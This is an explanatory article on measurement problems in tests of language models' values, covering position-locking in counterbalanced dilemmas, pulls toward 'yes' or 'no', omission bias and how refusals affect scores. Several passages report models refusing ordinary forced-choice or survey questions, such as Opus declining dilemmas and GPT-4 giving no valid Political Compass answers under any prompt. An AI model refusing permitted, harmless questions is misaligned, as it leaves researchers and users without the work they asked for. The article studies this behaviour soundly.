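Swapping two options exposes a position bias only if the tester looks at the two orders separately. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) show that when results are averaged over both orders, three of their nine models seem to have weak values or none, largely because they kept giving the same letter whichever option it stood for.

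### Eighteen dilemmas and one index

The researchers wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean, each a choice between two values, such as candour and care. They tried to make sure that no rule settled the choice, that the person choosing had the authority to decide, and that the two options were similar in length and framing. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, each time with a single letter. Each option was labelled A in 20 of the prompts and B in the other 20.

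If P is the share of the 40 answers that chose the first value, the extremity index is the average over all dilemmas of

|P − 0.5| × 2

A consistency index is 1 if a model always makes the same choice on each dilemma, and 0 if its answers to every dilemma split evenly. Testers who use this index tend to interpret a low score as a lack of commitment.

One dilemma sets fairness against the aggregate good. Claude Fable 5 chose fairness in 93% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B all 20 times in each order, so it chose fairness in none of 20 answers when fairness was A and all 20 when fairness was B. Its P is 20/40, or 0.50, so the dilemma adds nothing to its extremity.

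Random picking would typically score about 0.125 rather than 0, because forty coin tosses seldom split 20–20. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06, which is too even for coin tosses. It answered B 95% of the time, and a model that did so regardless of the content would score about 0.05.

### How many locks chance would produce

Won and colleagues count a dilemma as position-locked if the model's majority letter is the same in both orders. A 10–10 split has no majority, so it doesn't count. A dilemma will sometimes meet this definition by chance, even if the model picks each answer at random with equal probability.

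1. The chance that 20 tosses split 10–10 is 184,756/1,048,576, or 0.176.
2. The remaining 0.824 divides equally between a majority of As and a majority of Bs, 0.412 each.
3. The chance of the same majority in both orders is 0.412² + 0.412², or 0.339.

The coin-tosser would therefore lock on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas, with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the actual counts. Its last column is the share of dilemmas that were not locked, which is roughly the highest extremity a model could reach.

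| Model | Extremity | Locked dilemmas | Share not locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 | 0.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 | 0.83 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.00 |

Chance can't explain DeepSeek's 18. Coin tosses would match or exceed Opus's 11 about 1.7% of the time and Sonnet's 9 about 12% of the time. Won and colleagues therefore consider position-lock established for DeepSeek and Opus but not for Sonnet.

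The calculation is probably too conservative for Sonnet because it assumes a model that is undecided on all 18 dilemmas. On the nine where Sonnet wasn't locked, its average extremity was 0.87, so it can hardly have been undecided on more than two of them. Adding the nine locked dilemmas gives at most about 11 on which it could have been undecided. A model choosing at random on all 11 would lock on nine or more only about once in 600 tries, and a model with real preferences on some of them and no letter bias would do so even less often.

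Counting majorities also discards much of the evidence, because an 11–9 split in both orders counts the same as 20–0 in both. A fair coin would match Opus's 40 Bs out of 40 on the fairness dilemma about once in a trillion sets of 40 flips. Won and colleagues acknowledge that an exact test of the letter counts for each dilemma would be sharper.

### A correlation that had to be strong

Across the nine models, extremity and the share of locked dilemmas correlate at −0.986. As Won and colleagues say, this is largely built into the definitions. A locked dilemma has a P near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to extremity, so a model locked on 11 of 18 can't score much above 0.39, however firm its other choices are. Every model reached between 82% and 100% of its ceiling, except DeepSeek, which has a ceiling of 0 and a small score due to sampling noise. Since the ceiling falls as the share of locked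 dilemmas rises, the points were bound to lie close to a falling line.

Extremity is more informative when measured only on the dilemmas where a model wasn't locked. It was then 0.62 for Opus, 0.82 for Haiku, 0.87 for Sonnet and 0.95 for GPT-5.5. Leaving out the locked dilemmas inflates the figure slightly, but random answers would still score only about 0.16. So Opus did favour one side on many of the dilemmas where its letter followed the content, though less firmly than the other three.

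### The same models through different connections

The Anthropic models had answered through Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. According to Anthropic's *modifying system prompts*, Claude Code by default adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. Most of it is guidance on coding. DeepSeek had answered through a general-purpose agent program that left it little room to reason.

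Won and colleagues then repeated the test through each company's plain API, the direct connection that developers use, and again with reasoning enabled. Each table cell gives the extremity, then the number of locked dilemmas.

| Model | Original client | Plain API | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 (11) | 0.66 (7) | 0.64 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 (9) | 0.79 (5) | 0.67 (3) |
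| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 (1) | 0.85 (2) | 0.76 (1) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 (18) | – | 0.63 (4) |

DeepSeek has no middle reading because it returns an empty answer through the API when it has no room to reason. Opus's locked share fell from 0.61 to 0.39 and then to 0.22. The counts behind the last two shares would each be one higher if an exact tie counted as a lock.

An auditor who used only the original clients would have described Opus and DeepSeek as close to neutral on these dilemmas. The later readings show that this description depended on the connection. Won and colleagues claim only that the low scores were not evidence of neutrality, not that the readings with reasoning enabled are the models' true values.

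They also measured how far P moved on the average dilemma when the client changed. Sampling noise alone could produce a shift of up to about 0.09. Switching from Claude Code to the plain API shifted P by 0.31 for Opus and by 0.17 to 0.26 for the other three Anthropic models. GPT-5.5 seemed stable between its original client and the plain API, with a shift of only 0.008, but P shifted by 0.25 when the researchers used a third client.

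How a model is accessed also matters outside forced choices. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT interface as through the API. The title of another study, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), makes a broader claim.

### How much reasoning explains

A difference in reasoning can't explain the jump from 0.34 to 0.66, because reasoning was off in both Claude Code and the plain API, as Won and colleagues note. Elsewhere, though, they present the three conditions as allowing progressively more reasoning, and at one point they blame Claude Code for suppressing Opus's reasoning.

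Even with reasoning enabled and effort set to the maximum, Opus reasoned before only 127 of its 720 answers, and never on nine of the 18 dilemmas. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude always thinks at that effort level. Sonnet reasoned before 598 of its 720 answers. If reasoning removed the locks, Sonnet should have lost more of them than Opus, but it lost two at this step and Opus lost three.

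An appendix on later models supports the same conclusion. In a separate Korean run with reasoning enabled, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 were each position-locked on four dilemmas, and the newer Opus 5 on three. Opus 4.8 reasoned before about a fifth of its answers and Sonnet 4.6 before 99%, yet both were locked on the same number of dilemmas. Opus 5 also answered an English version at five effort levels. It never reasoned at the two lowest levels, but it was locked on at most one dilemma at any level, and its extremity stayed between 0.925 and 0.961.

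For DeepSeek, reasoning may well have made the difference, but the client changed at the same time.

Reasoning has a clearer effect on exams. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer to each of four letters in turn and measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy. Across eight models, asking for step-by-step thinking reduced the average gap from 8.0 points to 3.5. The result doesn't carry over reliably to preferences, where a choice between two defensible options has no right answer for reasoning to find. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models explain their reasoning before choosing an investment, the pull toward the first option grew in three of them, even relative to the weight they gave to expected return. In the fourth, it reversed direction and became stronger.

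### Refusals that a system prompt removed

Through the plain API, Opus refused to choose in 74 of 720 draws, or 10.3%. Its stated reasons were that a single letter would distort a judgement that depended on the situation, or that it wasn't the one entitled to decide. It never refused through Claude Code.

Won and colleagues tested whether a system prompt could cause this difference by adding a typical prompt for an AI agent to the plain API requests and changing nothing else. Opus refused 85 times out of 720 without the prompt and never with it. The prompt also changed which options the models chose, moving P by an average of 0.17 for Opus and 0.13 for Sonnet.

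A system prompt can make Opus comply with a forced choice, but this experiment doesn't explain the locks in Claude Code. Adding the prompt moved Opus's choices slightly further from those it had made in Claude Code, from an average distance of 0.31 to 0.34. Claude Code's own prompt may have a different effect, or something else about the client may be responsible.

Haiku behaved in the opposite way. It declined one dilemma in 26 of about 40 draws in Claude Code but never refused through the plain API. The researchers' software at first counted any A or B in a reply as a choice, including the letters in "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B", so the refusals looked like a lock on one letter. Counting only replies that begin with A or B removed the false lock.

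Refusals can also undo the counterbalancing. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused one choice between a gamble and a sure option in 89% of calls when the gamble came first, but in 1% when the sure option came first. Suppose the tester makes 100 calls in each order and the model answers B whenever it doesn't refuse. It would choose the sure option 11 times and the gamble 99 times. Pooling these answers would show a 90% preference for the gamble, although the model only ever answered B. Averaging the gamble's shares from the two orders would give 50%.

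### Korean prompts and a small set

Won and colleagues also ran the dilemmas in English on eight of the models, leaving out Claude Code and DeepSeek. P differed from its Korean value by an average of 0.15 to 0.26 per dilemma, depending on the model, and each model changed sides on two to six dilemmas. Opus's extremity rose from 0.66 in Korean to 0.82 in English, and it refused 5.1% of the time. With reasoning enabled, Opus reasoned before 78% of its answers in English and 21% in Korean.

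Translating a prompt also changes its length and wording, so these differences may not all come from the language. But Li and colleagues also found larger position effects outside English. With step-by-step reasoning, moving the right answer changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. The counts of 18, 11 and 9 locked dilemmas apply to Korean prompts sent through particular clients, and English prompts might have produced fewer.

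The set is also small, so one dilemma changes a model's locked share by almost six percentage points. The researchers chose the value labels themselves and did not validate the dilemmas as a psychological scale. These limitations matter more for ranking models by how firmly they hold their values than for showing that the index can fail, which takes only one dilemma.

### Disagreements in direction

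Position-lock distorts comparisons less when they consider only which side each model takes. Two models disagree if one chooses fairness in 90% of its answers and the other in 10%. But if the second model scores 50% because it is position-locked, the 40-point gap is not evidence that they disagree. Won and colleagues therefore count only dilemmas on which two models fall on opposite sides of 50%, each by more than 10 points.

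By this rule, Grok-3 and GPT-5.5 disagreed on 10 of the 18 dilemmas, and Fable 5 and Gemini on 9. Opus and Sonnet seemed to disagree on 7, but only 2 of these met the rule. DeepSeek disagreed with no other model, but its average distance from each of them was between 0.16 and 0.47, so a tester who used distance alone would have mistaken its habit of giving the same letter for a difference in values.

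These counts of disagreements between models should be compared with how often a single model's choice changes with the client or language, rather than with zero. Opus's choice changed on four dilemmas when the client changed, and GPT-5.4's changed on six when the language changed, though some of those changes may have involved preferences close to 50%. Ten disagreements between models is more than either count, but two or three would mean little unless they persisted across clients and languages.

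Won and colleagues turn their findings into five steps for reporting such a test:

1. Ask every question in both orders.
2. For each question, record whether the majority letter is the same in both orders.
3. Report the share of locked questions beside every extremity score.
4. Don't interpret a low score until position-lock has been ruled out. Compare the locked share, with its margin of error, with the share expected by chance.
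5. If there are many locks, also report the extremity on the remaining questions, but don't treat it as a substitute for the overall score.

The procedure takes little extra work, since a counterbalanced test already produces the necessary data. The comparison in the fourth step would be stronger if testers used the full letter counts and allowed for questions on which the model has a clear preference.

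### Invalid answer or indifference

Won and colleagues treat always giving the same letter as an invalid reading, because the test has measured the model's choice of letter rather than its values. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the same behaviour as a way for a model to express indifference when it has to pick a letter. The chance level of 0.339 can't show which interpretation is right, because it applies to an indifferent model that chooses at random. Buchanan and Foster found that most models put nearly all their probability on one letter even when the two options were identical.

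Indifference is hard to believe in DeepSeek's case, because the model would need to have no preference on any of the 18 dilemmas through one client and clear preferences on most of them through another. Indifference is harder to rule out for Opus. Changing the system prompt may have changed its preferences as well as how it used the letters, and it may have always given the same letter on the dilemmas where its preferences were weakest.

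A position-locked model can also be genuinely indifferent between the options. On eight questions of taste, such as the choice between two café names, Opus had an extremity of 0.03. Won and colleagues say they can't tell whether this reflects balanced indifference or position-lock. Coin tosses are an unlikely explanation, because they would give an extremity of about 0.125 with 40 draws per question and more with fewer. Opus must have tied most of its answers to the letters, but it may well have had no preference between the names.

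Adding questions with an obvious answer, in the same format and through the same client, would help decide between the two views. If DeepSeek still answered B when B was plainly worse, the test would be invalid for that client. Buchanan and Foster included such questions in their investment test, but Won and colleagues didn't, because they chose their 18 dilemmas to have no clear answer.

If a model passes that check, the tester can raise the stakes on one side of a dilemma in small steps, like the sums of money that GPT-4o compared with a car. The wider the range of stakes over which the model keeps giving the same letter, the less plausible it is that the model is indifferent between the options. The temperature test that Yin and colleagues used on résumés can't be run on Opus 4.8, which has no temperature setting.

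Won and colleagues' existing data could also be used to test whether Opus locks onto one letter in Claude Code because it is indifferent. If so, the locks should fall mainly on the dilemmas where its choices through the plain API were closest to even. If many fall on dilemmas where it chose one side nearly every time through the API, indifference could explain them only if Claude Code had also changed Opus's preferences.

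## Approve or oppose: separating a moral view from the pull of yes and no

Because "yes" and "no" have meanings of their own, a tester can't simply swap them like the letters A and B. The tester has to change the question instead, so that the same view calls for the opposite answer. Someone who says yes to "Do you approve?" should say no to "Do you oppose?" A model that says no to both hasn't expressed a clear view.

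### People as the baseline

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*) gave 22 dilemmas to several chat models and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Dolan (2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen of the dilemmas were moral, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, used logically equivalent rewordings and everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum.

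In moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most models also leaned toward the answer "no", which people did not. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model may say no both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay. In the Reddit dilemmas, the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. A perfectly consistent respondent would have no gap. If people are the baseline instead, the models' excess was between about 5 and 29 points.

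In the group dilemmas, a tester could easily mistake a tendency toward inaction for a moral value. As 404 Media reports, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in a job that helps others. A tester who used only the second kind of question would conclude that the models were almost perfectly altruistic. Across both kinds, the models chose the altruistic option about 75% of the time and inaction about 75% of the time, so these averages fit a preference for altruism and a preference for inaction equally well.

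Cheung and colleagues conclude that both biases probably come from the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Their paired questions show that the wording changes the answer, but not which feature of the wording causes the change.

### What a single "no" can mean

When a prompt ends with "Answer yes or no", "no" rejects the proposal, but it is also a particular word and the option printed last. A model might choose "no" for any of these reasons. Similar ambiguities have affected earlier research on machine morality. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' judgements, and argue that earlier conclusions can't be upheld.

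Huang separates the three possibilities with a larger set of questions. The experiment covered ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the tester requested. It used 20 dilemmas, most of them from Cheung and colleagues, and 1,353,104 requests. In each dilemma, one action breaks a moral rule or causes harm for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. The main results cover 18 dilemmas because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

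The basic unit is the flip pair, two questions that differ in one respect and call for opposite answers from anyone with a consistent view. Let p₊ be the chance that the model endorses the greater-good course when that takes a "yes", and p₋ the chance when it takes a "no". Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z estimates the model's moral view, from −1 if it always follows the rule to +1 if it always chooses the greater good. The model's pull toward "yes" or "no" is b, from −1 if it always says "no" to +1 if it always says "yes".

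In this invented example, the tester asks about one dilemma with the answers printed in both orders.

| Question | Answers printed as | Model says "yes" | Endorses the greater-good course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | yes or no | 30% | 30% |
| Do you oppose? | yes or no | 20% | 80% |
| Do you approve? | no or yes | 45% | 45% |
| Do you oppose? | no or yes | 35% | 65% |

When "yes" is printed first, z is 0.30 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.10, and b is 0.30 − 0.80 = −0.50. The model leans slightly toward the greater good and strongly toward "no". A tester would report 30% support after asking only the first question and 80% after asking only the second.

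With "no" printed first, z is again 0.10, but b is only −0.20. Changing the order reverses the pull of the position but not the pull of the word, so half the sum of the two values of b gives the word's share, (−0.50 − 0.20)/2 = −0.35. Half the difference gives the position's share, (−0.50 + 0.20)/2 = −0.15. The minus sign here means a pull toward the option printed last. The two shares add up to the original −0.50.

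### Replacing the words with letters

This calculation still can't distinguish the word "no" from the act of rejecting something, because the two always occur together. Huang therefore also used prompts that ask for a letter, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. These prompts vary the verb (approve or oppose), the letter that means yes and the order of the two answers, which gives eight versions.

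In half of the eight versions, each letter means yes; in half, yes comes first; and in half, yes favours the greater-good course. A model that chose only by letter, by position or by its moral view would therefore say yes half the time. Huang calls any excess above half "verdict attachment", a preference for the affirmative answer regardless of the question. The table compares three models that answered without reasoning first.

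| Model | b with "yes" first | Word's share | Position's share | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The share of "no" answers is (1 − b)/2, so Sonnet 4.5 must have answered "no" in more than 95% of its usable answers when "yes" came first. Printing "no" first would bring b to about −0.49, or roughly 75% "no". When the answer options were letters, Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no bias toward either verdict.

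GPT-5.6-Luna would pass a check that used only "yes" and "no", but with letters as labels it gave the affirmative answer 71% of the time. Huang's averages imply that Luna said it approved of the greater-good course in 57% of cases and opposed it in 85%. Consistent answers would add up to 100%. The attachment also appeared with four other pairs of labels, including 1 and 2, and at all three reasoning settings. Sonnet 5 was similar, with attachments of +0.26 and +0.32 in its two configurations and values of b close to zero.

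Huang concludes that a yes/no check can hide a large attachment to the affirmative verdict. For Luna, this would require a pull toward the word "no" that almost exactly cancels the attachment. The attachment may instead appear only when labels replace the words "yes" and "no", in which case the yes/no check was accurate for yes/no questions.

In a follow-up experiment, Huang used pairs of complete questions like those of Cheung and colleagues, in which each question asks about a different course of action, instead of changing one verb. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, while the word's share went from −0.03 to −0.29. Sonnet 4.5's pull toward "no" (b) hardly changed, moving from −0.91 to −0.96. These results support the narrower conclusion, which Huang acknowledges, that Luna's +0.42 is specific to the approve/oppose wording.

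A tester who wants only the model's view can avoid much of this problem by averaging the approve and oppose versions. A tendency to say yes raises endorsement in one version and lowers it in the other, so it cancels in z, whether it comes from the word or the verdict. It cancels exactly only if the rise and fall are equal, and a strong pull can still make a firm view look weak. In the letter test, Luna's z was about −0.28, which corresponds to choosing the greater good 36% of the time.

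Reasoning reduced the biases unevenly. Giving Sonnet 4.5 a reasoning budget brought b from −0.91 to about −0.21. In Luna, b stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every setting, although verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22. A model may also not reason when asked to. At low effort, Sonnet 5 did no reasoning in 99.1% of calls.

### "No" to both as a neutral answer

A model that answers "no" to both questions may simply be undecided about the policy, since an undecided person can truthfully say that they neither approve of it nor oppose it. If Sonnet 4.5 meant this, its −0.91 would measure neutrality, much as always giving the same letter might express indifference. Huang's baseline doesn't account for this possibility, because an undecided respondent scores zero on b only by answering at random.

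The letter test is the best evidence against this explanation. A respondent who neither approved nor opposed would choose the letter for "no" both times, so its verdict attachment would be close to −1. Sonnet 4.5's was +0.04. That estimate covers only 11 of the 18 dilemmas, because too many answers to the rest were unusable. But with the labels 1 and 2, there was data on all 18, and the attachment was only −0.13. So Sonnet 4.5 rarely rejected both statements unless it could answer with the word "no".

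Huang also points out that models nearly always took a side when they could answer in their own words. This is weaker evidence because the prompts asked for a decision. The example Huang prints begins "You must decide," and a person with no opinion would probably choose something too.

Neutrality can't explain Luna's answers in the letter test, because both approving of a course of action and opposing it isn't neutral. At most, the answers might reflect reasons for and against it.

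### Ratings as a reference

To check the binary answers, Huang asked the models to rate each course of action separately, with questions such as how morally acceptable it is. The 24 versions of the questions varied the scale (0–10 or 0–100), its direction, the wording and the course being rated. After converting all ratings to a 0–1 scale, Huang subtracted the average rating of the rule-following course from that of the greater-good course to get θ, which runs from −1 to +1. Zero means the model finds the two courses equally acceptable, so a model can express indifference without refusing or picking at random.

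The ratings were fairly stable. The typical spread of θ between versions was 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the configuration. In the median configuration, about 90% of that spread came from differences between versions and the rest from random variation in repeated answers.

Ratings can also reveal a real disagreement. In a dilemma based on Rwanda, Gemini 3 Flash scored +0.99, while the other models averaged around −0.7. Its free-text answers supported the same side as its ratings, and so did the sample of its explanations that Huang read. But ratings also depend on how the tester connects to the model. Huang compared two connections to Gemini 3 Flash, one of which added its own context, and found that θ differed by an average of 0.34.

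The ratings also help explain why b can be small. Huang fits a curve with two parameters to each model:

p₊ = L((θ + m)/s)

p₋ = L((θ − m)/s)

L is the logistic function, L(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The parameter m measures how far the form of the question shifts the model's answer, in units of θ. The parameter s measures how gradually the answer changes as θ changes. A small s means the model switches abruptly from one course to the other.

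Suppose m is −0.2 and s is 0.1. If the model rates the two courses equally, p₊ is 12% and p₋ is 88%, so b is −0.76. If θ is 0.8, both probabilities exceed 99% and b is almost zero. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but in the second its view is so strong that the bias barely affects its answers. A test with only easy dilemmas would therefore show little bias in almost any model.

Huang uses the curve to interpret three small values of b:

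- GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had 17 of 18 dilemmas close to a tie, where a pull should be easy to detect, and its fitted m for the answer word was only −0.03.
- Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas close to a tie, and the fit suggests two large pulls in opposite directions, toward "no" and toward the first option.
- Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning switched so abruptly between courses that the data couldn't determine how susceptible it was.

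Only GPT-5.4-mini's result is evidence of robustness, and the interval for its m, from −0.12 to +0.09, does not rule out a moderate effect. The result also concerns only the word. With letters, the same configuration had a verdict attachment of +0.22, so it gave the affirmative answer 61% of the time.

Huang tested the curve by predicting Haiku 4.5's average biases on ten new dilemmas. The predicted word bias was −0.44 and the measured bias was −0.49. The predicted position bias was −0.37 and the measured bias was −0.32. But predictions for individual dilemmas correlated only weakly with the results, at 0.20 and 0.39, and reusing the old average would have predicted the position bias better. The curve is more convincing as an explanation of why settled dilemmas hide bias than as a way to predict it.

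### Letting the model answer in its own words

Huang also removed the answer options. The model read the dilemma and wrote what it would do. Two other models, one Claude and one GPT, then separately classified the reply as choosing the greater good, following the rule or making no clear commitment. Both judges found a commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. They agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and in all 159 disagreements one judge found a commitment and the other did not.

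This shows that the replies were easy to classify, but not that they expressed a stable preference. A model could give a clear answer to one prompt and a clear opposite answer to another. Better evidence is the correlation between the written choices and the ratings, which had a median of 0.87 across the 21 configurations with both.

The written choices matched the binary answers just as well once Huang had averaged the paired versions of each question, so free text is not the only way to recover a model's view. Free text has the advantage of letting a model decline to choose, but whether a reply had committed to a choice was also the hardest thing to classify. Huang checked 120 difficult replies by hand without seeing the judges' labels, and agreed with the Claude judge on this question for 88% of them and with the GPT judge for 78%.

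The experiment's 1.35 million requests measure the models' answers precisely, but its main limitation is that it uses at most 18 dilemmas, many of which may have appeared in the models' training data. Of the 276 components that Huang reports, 139 had a 95% interval that excluded zero, compared with about 14 expected by chance, so some form of bias is beyond doubt. After a correction for the number of tests, 20 of the 23 configurations still showed at least one significant effect of 0.05 or more.

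### When doing nothing leads to opposite outcomes

Huang kept each story fixed and changed the way of answering. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, changed what happens if nobody intervenes. In one of their scenarios, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In one version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and the question is whether to have the friend kill the deer. In the other, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Answering "no" means doing nothing in both versions, but the deer goes on suffering in the first and dies quickly in the second.

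If a model's answer depends on the outcome, it should differ between the two versions. Lee and colleagues count answering "no" to both versions as omission bias and "yes" to both as action bias. They tested eight models on 218 such pairs and later added five more. The table gives the rates for six of the 13 models and the rates that coin tosses would produce.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome both times |
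|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.550 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.450 | 0.023 | 0.528 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.110 | 0.046 | 0.844 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.179 | 0.005 | 0.817 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | 0.063 | 0.227 | 0.710 |
| GPT-4o | 0.060 | 0.087 | 0.853 |

Among the eight models in the main group, omission bias ranged from 0.063 for Gemini-2.0-flash to 0.550 for Gemma-3-12B. A model with low omission bias can still be inconsistent. Gemini-2.0-flash and GPT-4o had almost the same omission bias, but Gemini was more than twice as likely to answer "yes" to both questions. Gemma-3-12B chose the same outcome less often than coin tosses would, but its answers clearly weren't random, since it hardly ever said "yes" to both questions.

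The rates also depend on how Lee and colleagues chose the scenarios. They started with 657 valid pairs and had GPT-4.1-mini answer each one from five philosophical perspectives, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. To select difficult dilemmas, they kept only the pairs in which at least two perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes. The eight models' average omission rate was 0.30 on these pairs, 0.17 on a random sample of all 657, and 0.12 on a random sample of the rejected ones. This fits Huang's finding that the form of a question matters most when a model has no strong view.

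### Inaction or the word "no"

"No" always means inaction in these pairs, so a pull toward the word would look exactly like a preference for doing nothing. Two more questions about the deer would distinguish the pull from the preference. The table shows how three imaginary models would answer, with the added questions in the second and fourth rows.

| Question | Wants a quick death | Always prefers inaction | Always says "no" |
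|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is waiting. Will you have the deer killed? | Yes | No | No |
| The friend is waiting. Will you leave things as they are? | No | Yes | No |
| The friend is about to act. Will you stop the friend? | No | No | No |
| The friend is about to act. Will you let the friend go ahead? | Yes | Yes | No |

Sonnet 4.5's omission rate of 0.179 might reflect the pull toward "no" that Huang measured, since it almost never answered "yes" to both versions of a scenario. But the pull can't have carried over at full strength, because a model that said "no" in 95% of its answers would say it to both versions of at least 90% of the scenarios. The pull may be weaker here because Lee and colleagues ask "Will you" rather than "Do you approve", or because their scenarios leave Sonnet 4.5 less undecided.

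The paper also tests four prompts that might reduce omission bias. Asking the eight models to think step by step lowered the average omission rate from 0.300 to 0.140, but it raised the rate of "yes" to both from 0.062 to 0.143, so about half of the improvement came from replacing one inconsistency with the other. Because the two rates were then almost equal, measuring only the overall balance between action and inaction would show no bias, although the models still contradicted themselves in 28% of the scenarios.

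Asking a model to state a general principle before answering lowered the average omission rate to 0.207, while asking it to imagine the same situation with the default reversed raised the rate to 0.567. Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps when a model settles on a principle before it commits to an answer, but their check gives this explanation limited support. Language about principles appeared in 61% of the cases where step-by-step reasoning turned a double "no" into a consistent pair, and in 62% of the cases that turned into a double "yes".

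### Whether inaction can be the neutral option

In a preference test about tasks, a tester may use "Do nothing" as the zero point, because leaving the task undone can be a real alternative to doing it. In a moral dilemma, doing nothing has consequences of its own. Treating it as neutral would make the neutral outcome the deer's continued suffering in one version and its death in the other. A tester who scores every "no" as abstention would therefore miss a choice between outcomes.

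A model that prefers inaction in both versions isn't necessarily biased. Someone may think causing harm is worse than allowing it, and so refuse both to order the killing and to prevent it. Lee and colleagues assume that a consistent philosophy favours the same outcome in both versions, which is true of utilitarianism but not of every moral view. They acknowledge that their measure doesn't imply that either action or inaction is morally better.

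The two versions may also differ in more than the default. A friend who is about to kill the deer has already judged that it should die, and stopping the friend means overruling that judgement. In another scenario, the person has already scheduled a bank transfer to repay a relative, which suggests a decision to repay, and the question is whether to cancel it. Lee and colleagues excluded defaults set by a superior, because a model might defer to authority, but a friend's decision or one's own earlier decision can also be a reason to leave things alone.

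People's answers can serve as a baseline without assuming that inaction is neutral. Cheung and colleagues had answers from people and models to the same dilemmas, so they could say that models favoured inaction more than people did. Lee and colleagues tested no people, so their rates show how often a model's preferred outcome changes with the default, but not whether it changes more often than a person's would.

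If the models were following a rule against causing harm, they should favour inaction mainly when acting would break it. According to Dolan, the models in the study by Cheung and colleagues favoured inaction more than people did whether or not the action broke a moral rule. In the group dilemmas, they also almost always chose the altruistic option when it meant doing nothing, such as staying in a job that helps others, but only about half the time when it meant acting. A rule against causing harm wouldn't explain that difference.

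## Refusals and neutral answers: whether to count them

Some models decline to choose even when a prompt offers only two answers, and others pick "it depends" whenever a prompt allows it. Testers usually write prompts that rule out such replies or delete them before calculating a score. Either practice can change which preference the test finds.

### The Political Compass Test with and without pressure

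The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The website places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the four answers.

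Röttger and colleagues gave ten chat models the test with its four answer options but didn't tell them to pick one. They counted an answer as valid if it chose a single option. Four models, including both versions of GPT-4, gave no valid answers. A version of Mistral 7B gave the most, for 75.8% of the propositions. The researchers then read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them the model said it couldn't express an opinion, but most still discussed the proposition. Sixty-three argued for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 were refusals.

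Next, they added one of four endings to the prompt, each more forceful than the last. The mildest told the model to answer only with the label, and the strongest warned that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time, while GPT-4 gave few or none under any ending. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but stopped complying once the prompt mentioned consequences. Which models had a measurable political position therefore depended on how forceful the ending was.

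In a final experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B responded in free text, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5's position differed from its multiple-choice answer on 19 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's differed on 23. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pressure, because the free-text prompts also required a clear stance. Every change was from agreeing to disagreeing. A general tendency to agree in the multiple-choice format, or to disagree in essays, could produce that pattern without any difference in political views.

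### Refusals in newer models

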